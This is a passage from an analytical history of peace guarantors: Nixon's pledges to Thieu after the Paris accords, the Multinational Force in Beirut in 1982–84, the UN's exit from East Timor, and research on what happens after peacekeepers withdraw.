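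An international commission, with observers from Canada, Hungary, Indonesia and Poland, was to investigate and report violations, but it had no means of stopping them. By mid-March 1973 Kissinger was telling Nixon that complaints to the commission had produced no results.

### Nixon's letters to Thieu

Thieu had rejected the draft agreement in October 1972. His most serious objection was that it left Northern troops in the South. Nixon could not get the North to withdraw them, so he promised Thieu that the United States would respond with force if the North broke the agreement. On 14 November, in a letter collected in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Vietnam* file, Nixon gave his "absolute assurance" that he intended to take "swift and severe retaliatory action" in that case. On 5 January, he promised to "respond with full force" (*Letter from Richard Nixon to Nguyen Van Thieu*,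 1973). In mid-January, he wrote that the United States would "react vigorously to violations", in a letter that Kissinger sent to Saigon (*Backchannel Message From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, 1973).

Nixon also threatened to sign without Thieu and end American aid if Thieu refused. Thieu told Nixon's envoy, Alexander Haig, that he was signing "not a treaty for peace but a treaty for continued U.S. support".

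The agreement contained no American promise to use force, and it required the United States to end all military activity against the North. The source notes in the Office of the Historian's *Paris Negotiations Collapse, October 24–December 13, 1972* show that Nixon's letter of 14 November was classified. The threat was not completely secret, however, because Kissinger warned North Vietnam's leaders of serious consequences when he visited Hanoi in February 1973. In April 1975 the White House maintained that Nixon's private statements to Thieu did not differ in substance from his public ones. This was partly fair, but a public warning of a vigorous reaction commits a president to less than a promise of "full force" does.

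A secret promise binds weakly because few people have a reason to keep it. Members of Congress could vote to stop the bombing without breaking a commitment they had approved, and Nixon's successor had not made the promise. Nixon himself would lose less face by breaking a promise that hardly anyone had read. Walter would not have counted Nixon's letters as a guarantee because they were secret. After the last American troops left on 29 March 1973, no force remained in the country to act as a trip wire.

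Publishing the letters might only have exposed how little support the promise had. House Democrats voted on 2 January 1973 to cut off all funds for the war, and Senate Democrats followed two days later, according to EBSCO's *President Nixon to President Thiêu*. Nixon wrote his "full force" letter on 5 January. Congress would probably have refused to approve the guarantee if he had asked. Nixon had warned Thieu in November 1972 that he could not retaliate effectively without public support.

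### The strikes Nixon postponed

The first test came within weeks. Between the ceasefire and the end of March 1973, the North sent between 345 and 465 tanks, up to 200 artillery pieces and 15,000 troops towards the South, according to the OSD Historical Office's *No Peace in Indochina*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history. On 10 March the defence secretary, Elliot Richardson, had given Kissinger three options: send a private warning, bomb the supply routes for two or three days, or repeat the massive bombing and mining of December 1972. Kissinger recommended the short bombing campaign, starting as soon as the North had released the next group of prisoners. Nixon approved the planning but set no date.

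On 20 March Nixon questioned whether an air raid was worthwhile just "to knock out a few trucks and tanks". He had no public support for more bombing, and he expected trouble in Congress. The next morning his counsel, John Dean, warned him that investigators were getting closer to him over Watergate, the break-in at the Democratic Party's headquarters and its cover-up. That evening Nixon postponed the strikes indefinitely.

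In April a North Vietnamese attack on a town in Laos gave the United States another occasion to retaliate. American aircraft bombed the area around the town, and planners prepared a much larger operation against supply routes and North Vietnamese troops in South Vietnam, with 80 B-52 sorties and 400 by smaller aircraft each day for four days. On 17 April Kissinger told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs that they would wait for the next provocation. Several followed, but by 23 April Kissinger had concluded that Nixon would not order any retaliation.

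Congress had not yet banned strikes to enforce the agreement, and Richardson told a House subcommittee in April 1973 that the president needed no new authority to respond. The United States also had the aircraft and was using them in Cambodia, where B-52s flew 390 sorties in a single week that spring. In a phone call that the Office of the Historian published as *Transcript of Telephone Conversation Between President Nixon and the President’s Assistant*, Nixon wanted to step up the bombing of Cambodia but insisted on being sure that a further strike had a worthwhile target.

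In June 1973, Kissinger persuaded North Vietnam to sign a communiqué reaffirming the agreement. The Office of the Historian's *Attempting To Implement the Accords, February 1973–December 1973* records that Nixon congratulated him on succeeding when he "had no cards". Congress voted to end the bombing about two weeks later.

### Congress bans the bombing and cuts the aid

On 31 May 1973 the Senate voted 63 to 19 to deny funds for military operations in Cambodia and Laos. Nixon vetoed the measure, but Congress attached similar bans to bills he needed to keep the government running. He negotiated a delay until 15 August, after which he could spend no money on combat in or over Cambodia, Laos, or North or South Vietnam.

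Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over another Nixon veto in November 1973. It requires a president who sends forces into hostilities to report to Congress within 48 hours, and to withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 at most, unless Congress approves. The resolution changed little in Indochina, because the August ban already prohibited any bombing there.

Nixon could still send weapons and supplies, but Congress approved much less than he asked for. The figures below, from the OSD Historical Office, combine military aid to South Vietnam and Laos. The American fiscal year then began in July.

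| Fiscal year | Administration's request | Ceiling Congress authorised | New money Congress approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | $2.1 billion, later reduced to $1.6 billion | $1.126 billion | $900 million |
| 1975 | $1.45 billion | $1 billion | $700 million |

With inflation and higher oil prices, $700 million would buy the South less than half the recommended ammunition and about a third of the fuel it needed. The American defence attaché in Saigon, General John Murray, thought this was enough to defend only the capital and the Mekong delta. William Clements, the deputy defence secretary, expected the South's forces to get through the year if the North launched no major offensive, though they would be "dangerously weakened" by the end. Meanwhile, the communist countries increased their shipments of goods to the North from 2.8 million tons in 1973 to 3.5 million in 1974.

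The American ambassador, Graham Martin, still believed that the president's pledges would somehow be honoured, and he ordered Murray not to explain the full extent of the aid problem to South Vietnamese commanders. They went on using supplies without knowing how severe the cuts would be. Thieu was also slow to adjust. He was confident of American help and kept his forces spread across the country instead of withdrawing them to areas that were easier to defend, which made the absence of that help more dangerous.

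### Phuoc Long and the fall of Saigon

Nixon resigned on 9 August 1974. The same day his successor, Gerald Ford, assured Thieu that existing American commitments were "still valid", but the ban on combat applied to Ford too.

In December 1974 Northern troops attacked Phuoc Long, a province north of Saigon, and on 6 January 1975 they captured its capital. The attack was partly a test of whether American bombers would return. The United States only protested, which strengthened the Northern leaders' belief that it would stay out. They still did not expect a quick victory. Jespersen writes in *Kissinger, Ford, and Congress* that Hanoi's planners had thought in 1974 that they would probably not win until 1979, and certainly not before 1976.

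The North attacked the Central Highlands in March. Thieu ordered a retreat that turned into a rout, and South Vietnam's large northern cities fell by the end of the month. In April Ford asked Congress for $722 million in emergency military aid, but Congress did not approve it. Northern troops entered Saigon on 30 April. General H. D. Smith, who had succeeded Murray, acknowledged in the final report of the Defense Attache Office that the South Vietnamese had "many failings of their own".

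### Three explanations

Nixon and Kissinger both blamed Congress. They believed the threat of bombing would have restrained the North if Congress had not banned the bombing and then cut the South's aid. Some evidence suggests the threat mattered. In December 1973, four months after the ban took effect, Kissinger met the North's chief negotiator, Le Duc Tho, and reported that Tho still took American warnings seriously. But Kissinger was reporting on the success of his own diplomacy. Nixon had also left large violations unpunished in March and April 1973, when he could still have ordered strikes.

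Nixon held back partly because he expected Congress to object, so the guarantee depended on a Congress that had never supported it. Enforcement would probably have taken more than one campaign. Richardson doubted that 48 hours of bombing would do much good, and Kissinger wanted it mainly for its psychological effect.

The historians Jeffrey Kimball and Ken Hughes argue that Nixon and Kissinger wanted a "decent interval" between the American withdrawal and the South's defeat, long enough for them to escape the blame. In his briefing papers for a secret trip to China in 1971, Kissinger wrote that he wanted such an interval. In August 1972 the White House taping system recorded Nixon doubting that South Vietnam could survive, and Kissinger looking for a formula that would hold things together for a year or two. In March 1973 Kissinger told officials that Nixon would not let the North take over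 the South by force, "particularly in 1973", which also fits this view.

Nixon and Kissinger's later conduct fits the "decent interval" thesis less well. Nixon overruled Richardson, who wanted to replace fewer of the South's lost weapons, and Kissinger pressed repeatedly for air strikes. In July 1974 Kissinger was still telling officials in private that the South's survival was vital to American policy elsewhere. Kimball and Hughes could answer that all this served to lengthen the interval before the South fell. The tapes and notes are strong evidence that Nixon and Kissinger were prepared to see the South fall eventually, but weaker evidence that they had decided to let it fall.

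Larry Berman argues in *No Peace, No Honor* (2001) that Nixon expected the North to break the agreement and planned to respond with continued bombing, but Watergate stopped him. Nixon's letters support this, as do the strike plans and the headquarters that the United States set up in Thailand in case the air war resumed. Kissinger also thought that Watergate had left Nixon unable to concentrate on Vietnam. But Nixon was having doubts about the strikes because of public opinion and Congress the day before John Dean warned him that Watergate threatened his presidency. The OSD Historical Office doubts that he could have sustained new bombing politically. Even Norris Cotton, a conservative Republican senator, did not want to spend "one red cent" on more fighting there.

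The most likely explanation is that Nixon meant his threat to enforce the agreement, but only if he could do so without too much political damage. By March 1973 he thought the damage would be too great. Congress then banned enforcement by law, and its cuts in aid left the South less able to manage alone. Congress therefore bears some responsibility for the South's defeat, but Nixon had already failed to act when the guarantee was first tested.

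### When a guarantee depends on one leader

One leader's promise to punish a breach works only if he is still in office when a party cheats, he is willing to act and the legislature lets him. Suppose the chances of these are 80, 80 and 70 percent. If they are independent, he will punish the breach only about 45 percent of the time, which is below the 50 percent needed in the earlier illustration. In Nixon's case, the Watergate scandal reduced all three chances because it distracted him, weakened him in Congress and finally forced him from office.

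Kissinger knew how much the agreement depended on Nixon personally. In a January 1973 message quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Settlement Accomplished*, he credited the breakthrough in the talks to Nixon's firmness and to the North's belief that neither Congress nor the public could sway him. A month later, after visiting Hanoi, he warned Nixon that the North might break the agreement if it decided that Nixon lacked the "domestic base or will to respond". Ford could not gain Nixon's reputation for ignoring critics just by repeating his promises.

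A peace can survive for some time after losing a personal guarantor. Sudan's settlement outlasted Haile Selassie's reign by nine years, probably because its internal terms held the two sides together without him. In Vietnam, by contrast, the council meant to bring the rivals together never met, and the North already had an army inside the South.

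## Why did the Multinational Force leave Beirut in 1984?

The United States had no troops left in Vietnam when the North broke the Paris agreement, but it did have troops in Beirut. They served in the Multinational Force alongside French and Italian soldiers, later joined by a small British contingent. The force deployed twice. It first left in September 1982, days before a massacre of Palestinian civilians whose safety the United States had guaranteed. It left again in early 1984, after a bombing killed 241 Americans, and most accounts attribute this second withdrawal to those deaths.

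### Lebanon's power-sharing and civil war

Lebanon's leaders divided power by religious community under an unwritten pact of 1943. The president always came from the Maronites, the largest Christian community, while the prime minister was a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim. Parliament had six Christian members for every five who were Muslim or Druze, a small faith that grew out of Shia Islam. These shares rested on a 1932 census, and no government has held another, although Muslims probably came to outnumber Christians. Community leaders kept the army and civil service weak so that no president could use them against the other communities.

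This arrangement broke down over the presence of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). Jordan drove the PLO out in 1970 and 1971, and the group's leaders and several thousand fighters moved to Lebanon and attacked Israel from there. Most Maronite leaders opposed them, while many Muslims supported them. Both sides armed themselves, and civil war broke out in 1975. Syria sent in its army the next year, at first to help the Maronite militias, and Lebanon split into areas controlled by Syrian troops and rival militias. Israel invaded in June 1982 to destroy the PLO. Alliances kept shifting, and people fought within their own communities as well as against others. The civil war lasted until 1990, a year after the Taif Agreement gave Muslims an equal share of seats in parliament.

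### The first force and its promise

Within a week of invading, Israel had surrounded the PLO in West Beirut. An American envoy, Philip Habib, negotiated terms for its fighters to leave, but the PLO faced a commitment problem because nobody would protect the civilians in the refugee camps from Israel and its Maronite allies once the fighters had gone. The PLO therefore wanted an international force to stay for a long time. The historian Rashid Khalidi writes in The Nation's *The United States Was Responsible for the 1982 Massacre of Palestinians* that Habib refused, but sent written assurances about the camps' safety on 4 and 6 August. According to a chronology by the Institute for Palestine Studies, the PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat, called the American pledge "fundamental" to the decision to leave.

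The final text, the *Departure Plan* (1982), qualified that pledge. The United States would guarantee the civilians' safety "on the basis of assurances" from Israel and certain Lebanese groups. The guarantee thus depended on the word of the people the Palestinians feared, and the plan did not specify what the United States would do if they broke it. About 800 Marines were to join French and Italian troops to help the Lebanese army oversee the evacuation. They were not to fight, and they had to leave within 30 days. When a reporter asked President Ronald Reagan whether he would withdraw the Marines immediately if someone shot at them, he answered, "Yes. Yes," according to a transcript from the Reagan Library (1982). His public answer showed opponents of the force that they could make it leave by shooting at it.

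The evacuation went smoothly, and some 10,000 fighters left. The plan called for the force to stay in Beirut until at least 21 September to help secure the city. But according to Evans and Potter's *When Do Leaders Change Course?* (2019), a study based on declassified American records, the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had opposed the deployment and ordered the Marines out early. They sailed on 10 September under banners reading "Mission Accomplished Farewell". Reagan said the United States was "keeping our commitment to have them out within 30 days", but he kept that promise to Americans at the expense of his promise to the Palestinians.

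On 14 September an assassin killed Lebanon's president-elect, Bashir Gemayel, a Maronite militia leader allied with Israel. The Israeli army moved into West Beirut, surrounded the Sabra and Shatila camps and let in militiamen linked to Gemayel's Phalange party. From 16 to 18 September the militiamen massacred Palestinian and Lebanese civilians by the light of Israeli flares. Estimates of the dead range from 762 to 3,500, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New documents shed light on 1982 Sabra Shatila massacres*. Seth Anziska notes in The New York Review of Books that the historian Bayan al-Hout has verified the names of at least 1,390 victims.

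On 17 September, while the massacre was under way, the American diplomat Morris Draper urged Israeli officials to withdraw their forces from West Beirut. Ariel Sharon, the Israeli defence minister, replied that thousands of terrorists were still there and that Israel would kill them. Draper did not challenge the claim, and Anziska argues that his acquiescence prolonged the massacre.

Secretary of State George Shultz rejected the charge that the Marines had left too soon, according to JTA's *Reagan Demanded Israel Leave All of Beirut, State Dept. Says*. If they had kept to the timetable, they would still have been in Beirut on 16 September 1982, when the Sabra and Shatila massacre began. A few hundred Marines with unloaded weapons could not have stopped the Israeli army, but Israel might have hesitated to advance past its main ally's troops, and the militiamen reached the camps only through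 Israeli lines. Staying would probably have made the massacre less likely, though it would not have protected the camps in October.

### From presence to partisanship

Reagan, horrified by the massacre and anxious to answer accusations of American complicity, sent the Marines back on 29 September, again with French and Italian troops. This time they were to help remove the Syrian and Israeli armies from Lebanon, strengthen the Lebanese army and help the government regain control. Shultz declined to set an end date. The Marines were ordered to "establish an environment" in which the Lebanese army could do its job, and they were to do this mostly by being present. Their commanders took this to mean being visible without seeming threatening. The foreword to Frank's *U.S. Marines in Lebanon, 1982-1984* (1987), the Marine Corps's official history, calls the mission "ambiguous".

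The force could look neutral only as long as the Lebanese army did. The army answered to President Amin Gemayel, Bashir's brother. The Marines began training its soldiers in November 1982 and were sharing checkpoints with them by January. In April 1983 a bomb destroyed the American embassy and killed about 60 people. On 17 May, after an American diplomatic push, Lebanon and Israel signed an agreement for Israel to withdraw. Israel would leave only if Syria and the PLO left at the same time, but neither had taken part in the talks. Syria refused and backed a coalition of Lebanese factions that opposed the agreement. Israel and Syria both occupied parts of Lebanon, and the Marines were now helping the army of a government that had made a deal with Israel and was fighting Syria's Lebanese allies.

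In early September 1983 Israel pulled back from the mountains above Beirut. Druze fighters routed the Christian militia there, then attacked the Lebanese army at Suq al-Gharb, a town overlooking the airport where the Marines had their base. Officials in Washington decided that the Marines would be in danger if the army lost the town, so they classed helping the army as self-defence. On 19 September American warships shelled the army's attackers. Officials insisted in the orders that the mission had not changed, but many Lebanese no longer considered the force neutral.

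Attacks on the Marines were already rising before the shelling, and they increased after it. Between 4 August and 7 September, clashes killed four Marines and wounded 28, more than three times the casualties of the previous ten months.

### The bombing and the Long Commission

Early on 23 October 1983, a suicide bomber from a pro-Iranian Shia faction drove a truck into the building where about 350 members of the Marine battalion were living. The explosion, equal to more than 12,000 pounds of TNT, killed 241 Americans. At almost the same time, another bomber killed 58 French soldiers at their barracks.

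Weinberger appointed an inquiry under a retired admiral, Robert Long. The DOD Commission (1983), usually called the Long Commission, found that the Marines had received over 100 warnings of car bombs since May, few of which specified when or how an attack might come. It blamed the battalion's commander for putting so many men in one building, and his superior for approving this and telling sentries at several posts not to load their weapons. It also blamed the chain of command above them for failing to correct either mistake.

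The Long Commission found that the Marines' safety had depended on four conditions: peaceful surroundings, protection by the Lebanese army, a short stay and evacuation if anyone attacked them. By the end of September 1983 the surroundings were plainly hostile, but the Marines had received no suitable new instructions. American leaders had kept expanding the military role while diplomacy stalled, perhaps without recognising how much conditions had changed. The commission could not establish whether the shelling at Suq al-Gharb had led to the bombing. Some officials thought the bombers would have struck anyway, while most in the military chain of command saw some connection.

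According to Evans and Potter, Weinberger wanted the inquiry partly to strengthen his case for leaving. This is a reason to treat its criticism of the policy with some caution, although the report also strongly criticized his own department.

### Did the casualties drive the withdrawal?

Evans and Potter's findings contradict the Israeli historian Benny Morris's claim that the deaths in Beirut "instantly broke Washington's resolve". Within days of the bombing, Reagan signed directives, drafted by his staff before the attack, that allowed American forces to support Lebanese army positions outside Beirut. On 27 October he told the public that the bombers had struck because the force was succeeding. Polling for his party then found that two-thirds of voters agreed that Americans should not be driven out of Lebanon. In mid-September, before the bombing, only 17 percent of Americans had favoured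 continued participation, though the questions differed.

The deaths deepened an existing division in Washington. Shultz and the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, believed that a firm American presence would persuade Syria and Israel to compromise, so they saw the bombing as a reason to stay. Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General John Vessey, saw it as further proof that the mission could not work.

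Weinberger argued that the mission had always depended on a diplomatic settlement. He later wrote that without one, no military action could succeed "unless we declared war" and forced the occupying armies out. He was probably right, since progress towards all three American aims had stalled by the autumn of 1983. But the mission was about as hopeless in September 1983 as in February 1984, so the lack of an achievable purpose cannot explain why the Marines left when they did.

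On 4 December, after Syrian gunners had fired at American reconnaissance planes, 28 American bombers attacked Syrian positions. The Syrians shot down two, killing one pilot and capturing another. McFarlane had expected military pressure to make Syria give way, but after the raid failed he supported planning for a withdrawal. Reagan still did not want to leave. By 30 January, approval of his performance in Lebanon had fallen to 33 percent, and for the first time a White House poll found a majority for immediate withdrawal. Three days later he told reporters that his critics might be willing to surrender, "but I'm not".

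On 3 February, as militias attacked the Lebanese army in and around Beirut, the Shia leader Nabih Berri called on Muslim ministers to resign and on soldiers to abandon their posts. An entire brigade deserted, and within a week the army had collapsed. Vice President George H. W. Bush chaired a meeting on 7 February, while Shultz was in Grenada, at which only the State Department wanted to keep the Marines in Beirut. Reagan, who was campaigning, accepted the majority's advice by telephone. The last Marines left on 26 February. The British and Italians also left that month, and the French by the end of March.

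Evans and Potter conclude that the Lebanese army's collapse, not the bombing, forced the decision. Their evidence is strong on the timing, but weaker on whether the Americans would otherwise have stayed for long. On 1 February, before the collapse, Reagan had approved in principle a plan to replace the Marines with a smaller, more mobile force. Evans and Potter interpret this mainly as a way to stop Congress from setting a deadline. They think that if the army had held, Reagan might have increased his support for it, or the Marines might have left gradually over the spring.

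The casualties also influenced the decision to leave. Bush had supported the intervention until he visited the Marines after the bombing, and he came home convinced that the government urgently needed a plan to withdraw them. Once the army had collapsed, the Marines could stay only if the United States sent far more troops, which Reagan was reluctant to do after Vietnam. The collapse probably determined when the Marines left, while the fear of more deaths helped to rule out sending reinforcements. The Office of the Historian lists its volume of documents on these months as awaiting clearance, so this judgement may change.

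### Aiming at a guarantor's tolerance for losses

The Long Commission concluded that the bombers' sponsors meant to defeat American objectives in Lebanon. They could not have beaten the American armed forces, but they did not need to, because a guarantor stops enforcing a settlement once the burden outweighs its stake. An opponent can therefore drive a guarantor out by raising its losses, and has to do less harm when the guarantor's stake is smaller.

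In a hypothetical case, a settlement is worth 40 to a distant power and 200 to a neighbour. Each multiplies that value by the chance that staying will save the settlement, then compares the result with the further losses it expects.

| Situation | Chance of success | Expected losses | Distant power's expected benefit | Neighbour's expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 75 percent | 20 | 30, so it stays | 150, so it stays |
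| After a bombing | 75 percent | 28 | 30, so it stays | 150, so it stays |
| After a bombing and the collapse of the local army | 25 percent | 28 | 10, so it leaves | 50, so it stays |
| After the army's collapse alone | 25 percent | 20 | 10, so it leaves | 50, so it stays |

While the local army holds, attackers must push expected losses above 30 to remove the distant power, but above 150 to remove the neighbour. A stronger guarantor may prevent more attacks, but its strength does not make it willing to tolerate more of them. Attackers can also reduce the guarantor's chance of success by breaking its local ally, as the militias did in February 1984.

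In December 1983 the CIA judged that Hafez al-Assad, the president of neighbouring Syria, was confident he could "afford to pay a higher price than either the United States or Israel".

Attacking a guarantor can backfire if its leaders see the conflict as a test of their resolve. Reagan saw it that way, and the bombing seems to have made him value staying more. If the distant power's stake rose from 40 to 60, its expected benefit from staying after a bombing would be 45 instead of 30, so it could bear heavier losses. But after the local army collapsed, the benefit would be only 15, and the distant power would still leave.

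A guarantor can also discourage attacks by retaliating. Walter's trip wire works only if the enemy expects retaliation. American intelligence linked Iran and Syria to the bombing, but Weinberger thought the evidence was insufficient. His department cancelled its plans for a reprisal after France bombed the suspected bases on its own in mid-November.

In his speech after the bombing, Reagan insisted that the Marines were in Lebanon to protect American interests. The day after the last Marines left, his officials announced that the United States would no longer play an active role in reconciling the Lebanese factions.

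## What happens when peacekeepers leave early?

The Marines left Beirut after the army they supported had collapsed. Peacekeepers also leave places where nobody is attacking them, because the governments behind a mission think its work is done or want to spend the money elsewhere. The UN withdrew its last troops from East Timor (Timor-Leste) in May 2005. A year later the country's army and police were fighting each other in the capital, Dili.

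Indonesia gave up East Timor after a referendum in 1999, ending a 24-year occupation, and kept no share in its government, so this was not a classic power-sharing settlement. The UN then governed the territory itself and built a new state. The case is still relevant to guarantors because the new state had two rival armed forces and outsiders had to judge when they could safely leave.

### From 9,000 troops to a few dozen advisers

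After the Timorese voted for independence, militias and the Indonesian army destroyed much of the territory. InterFET, an Australian-led force, restored order in five months, and a series of UN missions followed.

| Mission | Period | Main task | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNTAET | October 1999 to May 2002 | Govern the territory until independence | Up to 8,950 troops and 1,640 police |
| UNMISET | May 2002 to May 2005 | Support the new government | At first 5,000 troops and 1,250 police; from May 2004, 310 troops, a response unit of 125 and 157 police advisers |
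| UNOTIL | May 2005 to August 2006 | Advise ministries and police | No combat troops; up to 45 civilian advisers, plus police and military advisers |
| UNMIT | August 2006 to December 2012 | Police the country and rebuild its police | 1,608 police and 34 military liaison officers in April 2008 |

In April 2005 the UN Security Council thought the work was nearly finished. Its *Resolution 1599* commended the Timorese for "the peace and stability they have achieved". It urged everyone involved to start planning a "smooth and rapid transition" to ordinary development aid (United Nations press release, 2005).

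The record only partly supports the argument Gunn (2008) makes in *The United Nations, the Peacebuilding Commission and the Future of East Timor*, that the Council ended UNOTIL too early and against the advice of the secretary-general, Kofi Annan. Gunn blames Australia and Japan for opposing a longer mission. UNOTIL was still in the country when the fighting began, and Annan's report of February 2005 had recommended creating it, according to Security Council Report, a research organisation. In the spring of 2006 Annan wanted the UN to stay on after UNOTIL, but UN News (2006) describes his proposal as a one-year political office with police trainers and a unit to help with elections. Such an office could not have separated two armed forces. The troops' departure in 2005 mattered most, and Timor's government had supported it, as the U.S. Institute of Peace (2006) notes.

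### The army and police turn on each other

The army had grown out of the guerrilla movement that fought Indonesia, while the UN had brought back many police officers who had served under Indonesian rule. After independence the army had no enemy to fight and resented the police's clearer role and greater resources, according to *Suggestions for the Next United Nations Mission in Timor-Leste* (Scheiner 2006). Scheiner worked for La'o Hamutuk, a Timorese group that monitored the UN.

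A United Nations inquiry (2006) traced how the crisis unfolded. In January 2006 a group of soldiers petitioned President Xanana Gusmão and the army's commander, complaining of discrimination against men from the west of the country. They abandoned their barracks in February, and in March the army dismissed 591 of them. Gusmão criticised the decision in a speech that referred to the division between east and west, and the inquiry thought the speech made matters worse.

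A demonstration by the dismissed soldiers turned violent on 28 April, and five people died. The government sent in the army to help the police. A few days later Major Alfredo Reinado deserted, taking military police, civilian police and weapons with him. The interior minister, Rogério Lobato, gave police weapons to groups of civilians, and the army later armed civilians too. On 24 May police officers joined Lobato's civilians and some of the dismissed soldiers in an attack on army troops outside Dili.

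The next day soldiers and police fought around the national police headquarters. UN staff tried to lead a group of unarmed police to safety, but soldiers opened fire on them. Human Rights Watch put the number of police killed at eight. The inquiry's chronology of the whole crisis lists a total of 33 deaths. About 155,000 people fled their homes, according to UN News' *UN’s Timor-Leste mission extended briefly while Council mulls future options* (2006). That was roughly one in seven Timorese.

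The government had asked Australia, New Zealand, Malaysia and Portugal for help on 24 May, and Australian commandos landed the next day. The force that followed had about 3,200 soldiers, 2,500 of them Australian, and Australia kept it outside UN command. Lobato resigned on 1 June and the prime minister, Mari Alkatiri, on 26 June. In August the Security Council created UNMIT, which stayed longer than UNTAET and UNMISET combined.

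### Would a longer stay have prevented the crisis?

Scheiner wrote that by June 2006 there was widespread agreement that the UN had left too soon. But the International Crisis Group's *Timor-Leste* (2010) attributes the violence more to leaders' failure to deal with political disputes than to any technical weakness in the army and police.

Both explanations can be right, because troops and trainers do different jobs. A few hundred foreign soldiers in Dili might well have kept the army and police apart in May 2006. The Australian-led force soon stopped the battles between them, although gangs kept burning houses. But if the Council had kept the troops for one more year, their mandate would have ended on 20 May 2006, three days before the worst of the fighting began.

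More years of police training would probably have achieved much less. The ministers and officers who handed out weapons did not do so for lack of training. Scheiner thought a similar crisis might have followed even if UNTAET and UNMISET had lasted twice as long with the same methods, staff and priorities. UNMIT's experience supports him. By 2010, after a decade of international help, only about a tenth of Timorese police officers had reached the target score in an exam on law and basic procedure. The border police commander said the UN had never supervised or trained his unit.

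The violence of 2008 is harder to interpret. That February, armed rebels attacked the president and the prime minister, although Timor-Leste had about 1,600 UN police and 780 Australian soldiers. The president, José Ramos-Horta, nearly died, and the rebels' leader, Alfredo Reinado, was killed. Unlike in 2006, the army and police did not turn on each other. The foreign forces may have deterred them, or Timorese leaders may have learned from the earlier crisis.

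Timorese politicians would also have had to accept a longer stay. Crisis Group's *Self Determination and Peace Operations in Timor-Leste* (2012), a speech to an Australian conference, argues that they were never likely to. UNTAET felt like an occupation to many Timorese, and their leaders pushed for it to leave sooner. A small armed unit, kept in Dili until after the 2007 elections, would have been easier for them to accept than another large mission. The unit would probably have saved lives in May 2006, but somebody would still have had to settle the soldiers' complaints.

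### What usually happens after peacekeepers leave

Kissling and Smidt (2023), in *(UN-)Protected Elections*, studied election periods in every African country that hosted UN peacekeepers between 2001 and 2017. They compared violence across provinces as troop numbers fell, allowing for earlier trends in each province. Electoral violence did not increase after withdrawals, although they had expected a brief rise because the people organising it would have less to fear from outsiders. Overall political violence did jump. This increase matters more for power-sharing governments, since former enemies can break a settlement at any time.

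*In Search of Lost Peace* (Zeng 2025), a working paper, studies the longer-term effects of UN deployments in Africa from 1994 to 2020. It divides the continent into squares about 55 kilometres wide and analyses the 2,924 that had deadly conflict, peacekeepers or both. Peacekeepers served in 516 of them. The likelihood of any deadly conflict in a square fell by about 10 percentage points in the year peacekeepers arrived and by 20 points after ten years. However, the number of deaths was significantly higher eight to ten years after their arrival.

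Zeng links the later deaths to the peacekeepers' withdrawal, which is plausible because the average deployment lasted 5.9 years. But Zeng measures time from the peacekeepers' arrival, so the later results combine squares they had left with some where they were still serving. Conflict was also becoming more likely in these squares before the peacekeepers arrived, which makes it harder to estimate what would have happened without them.

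Departures can also damage an economy, and Scheiner thought unemployed young men in Dili had made the 2006 crisis worse. Beber and colleagues (2019) found that national economic growth drops sharply when a mission closes. At the local level the evidence conflicts. Zeng measures economic activity by the light visible from space at night and finds that it declined after peacekeepers left. *Do the Lights Stay on?* (Cil, Fjelde and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of measure for African missions from 1994 to 2012. It matches places that had hosted peacekeepers with similar places that never had, and reaches a more hopeful conclusion.

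Each extra 1,000 troops made the brightest spot in a square about 2.1 points brighter on a scale from 0 to 63. Five years after peacekeepers left, that spot was still about 1.5 points brighter than otherwise expected. But the average light across the square rose by only 0.025 points, so any lasting benefit was probably confined to a small area. Squares near large deployments did worse than others, which may help explain why a national economy can suffer while the towns that hosted peacekeepers gain.

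In *What is the State of the State when UN Peacekeeping Operations Leave?*, Meiske and Ruggeri examined large UN missions sent to civil conflicts since the Cold War. They found that in the ten years after a mission closed, the level of conflict did not change significantly, but elections became less free and fair, and civil liberties and protection from state violence deteriorated. A former rebel party could lose its share of power this way without a return to war.

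These studies mostly compare places with and without peacekeepers, rather than early departures with later ones. They give reason to expect trouble after an exit but cannot show how much another year or two would have helped.

### Missions that have closed or shrunk since 2023

Planners once assumed that the UN would withdraw gradually as a country became safer. According to *Protection After UN Peacekeeping Mission Departures* (Gorur, 2025), political pressure and lack of money now force missions out of countries where violence is still high. In several of these countries, government forces have been among the worst abusers of civilians.

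Mali's military government ordered the UN mission to leave in 2023. One of the mission's tasks was to support a 2015 peace agreement between the government and armed groups in the north. Fighting between them resumed as the peacekeepers handed over their northern bases, and in January 2024 the government renounced the agreement. A UN mission normally needs the consent of the host government, which is often a party to the settlement and can order the peacekeepers out even if the rebels want them to stay.

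In the Democratic Republic of Congo the UN withdrawal has been gradual. Peacekeepers left the eastern province of South Kivu in mid-2024, and M23 rebels took its capital, Bukavu, in February 2025. Keeping peacekeepers in Bukavu might not have saved it, because a few weeks earlier the rebels had captured Goma, in the neighbouring province, where the UN still had troops.

In August 2025 the Security Council voted to end the mandate of the peacekeepers in southern Lebanon on 31 December 2026 and gave them a year to withdraw. Two months later, the UN announced that a shortage of money would force it to cut about a quarter of its peacekeepers worldwide.

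### Leaving on a date or when conditions are met

If the guarantor's departure date is fixed, each party knows when it can break the settlement without being punished. In the earlier illustration, keeping the settlement was worth 50 to the government. An unpunished breach was worth 70 if a strike had an 80 percent chance of success. Suppose reforms to the army and courts lower that chance by five percentage points a year. If the guarantor leaves after two years, the chance is still 70 percent and a breach is worth 60, so the government will strike. After five years, the chance is 55 percent and a breach is worth 45, so the guarantor can leave safely. If the reforms achieve nothing, staying for five years only delays the breach.

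A guarantor should leave when the parties would no longer gain by breaking the settlement, regardless of the date. The UN has tried something like this with benchmarks, which are conditions a country should meet before a mission closes. It used them in Sierra Leone, where war has not returned, although the rebels had disarmed before the mission began to leave.

UN peacekeepers have left Liberia twice, once quickly and once slowly. The first mission left in 1997, soon after an election, and the country returned to war. The next mission arrived in 2003, reduced its troops over about ten years and handed security to Liberian forces two years before it closed in 2018. The slower exit has worked better so far, but its pace may not be the only reason. Charles Taylor, the former warlord who won the 1997 election, had gone into exile before it began.

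Nobody can measure the chance that an attack would succeed, so officials base benchmarks for withdrawal on things they can count, such as trained police officers or districts handed over. The side that wants the peacekeepers gone can exaggerate its progress, and the side that fears their departure has a reason to stall.

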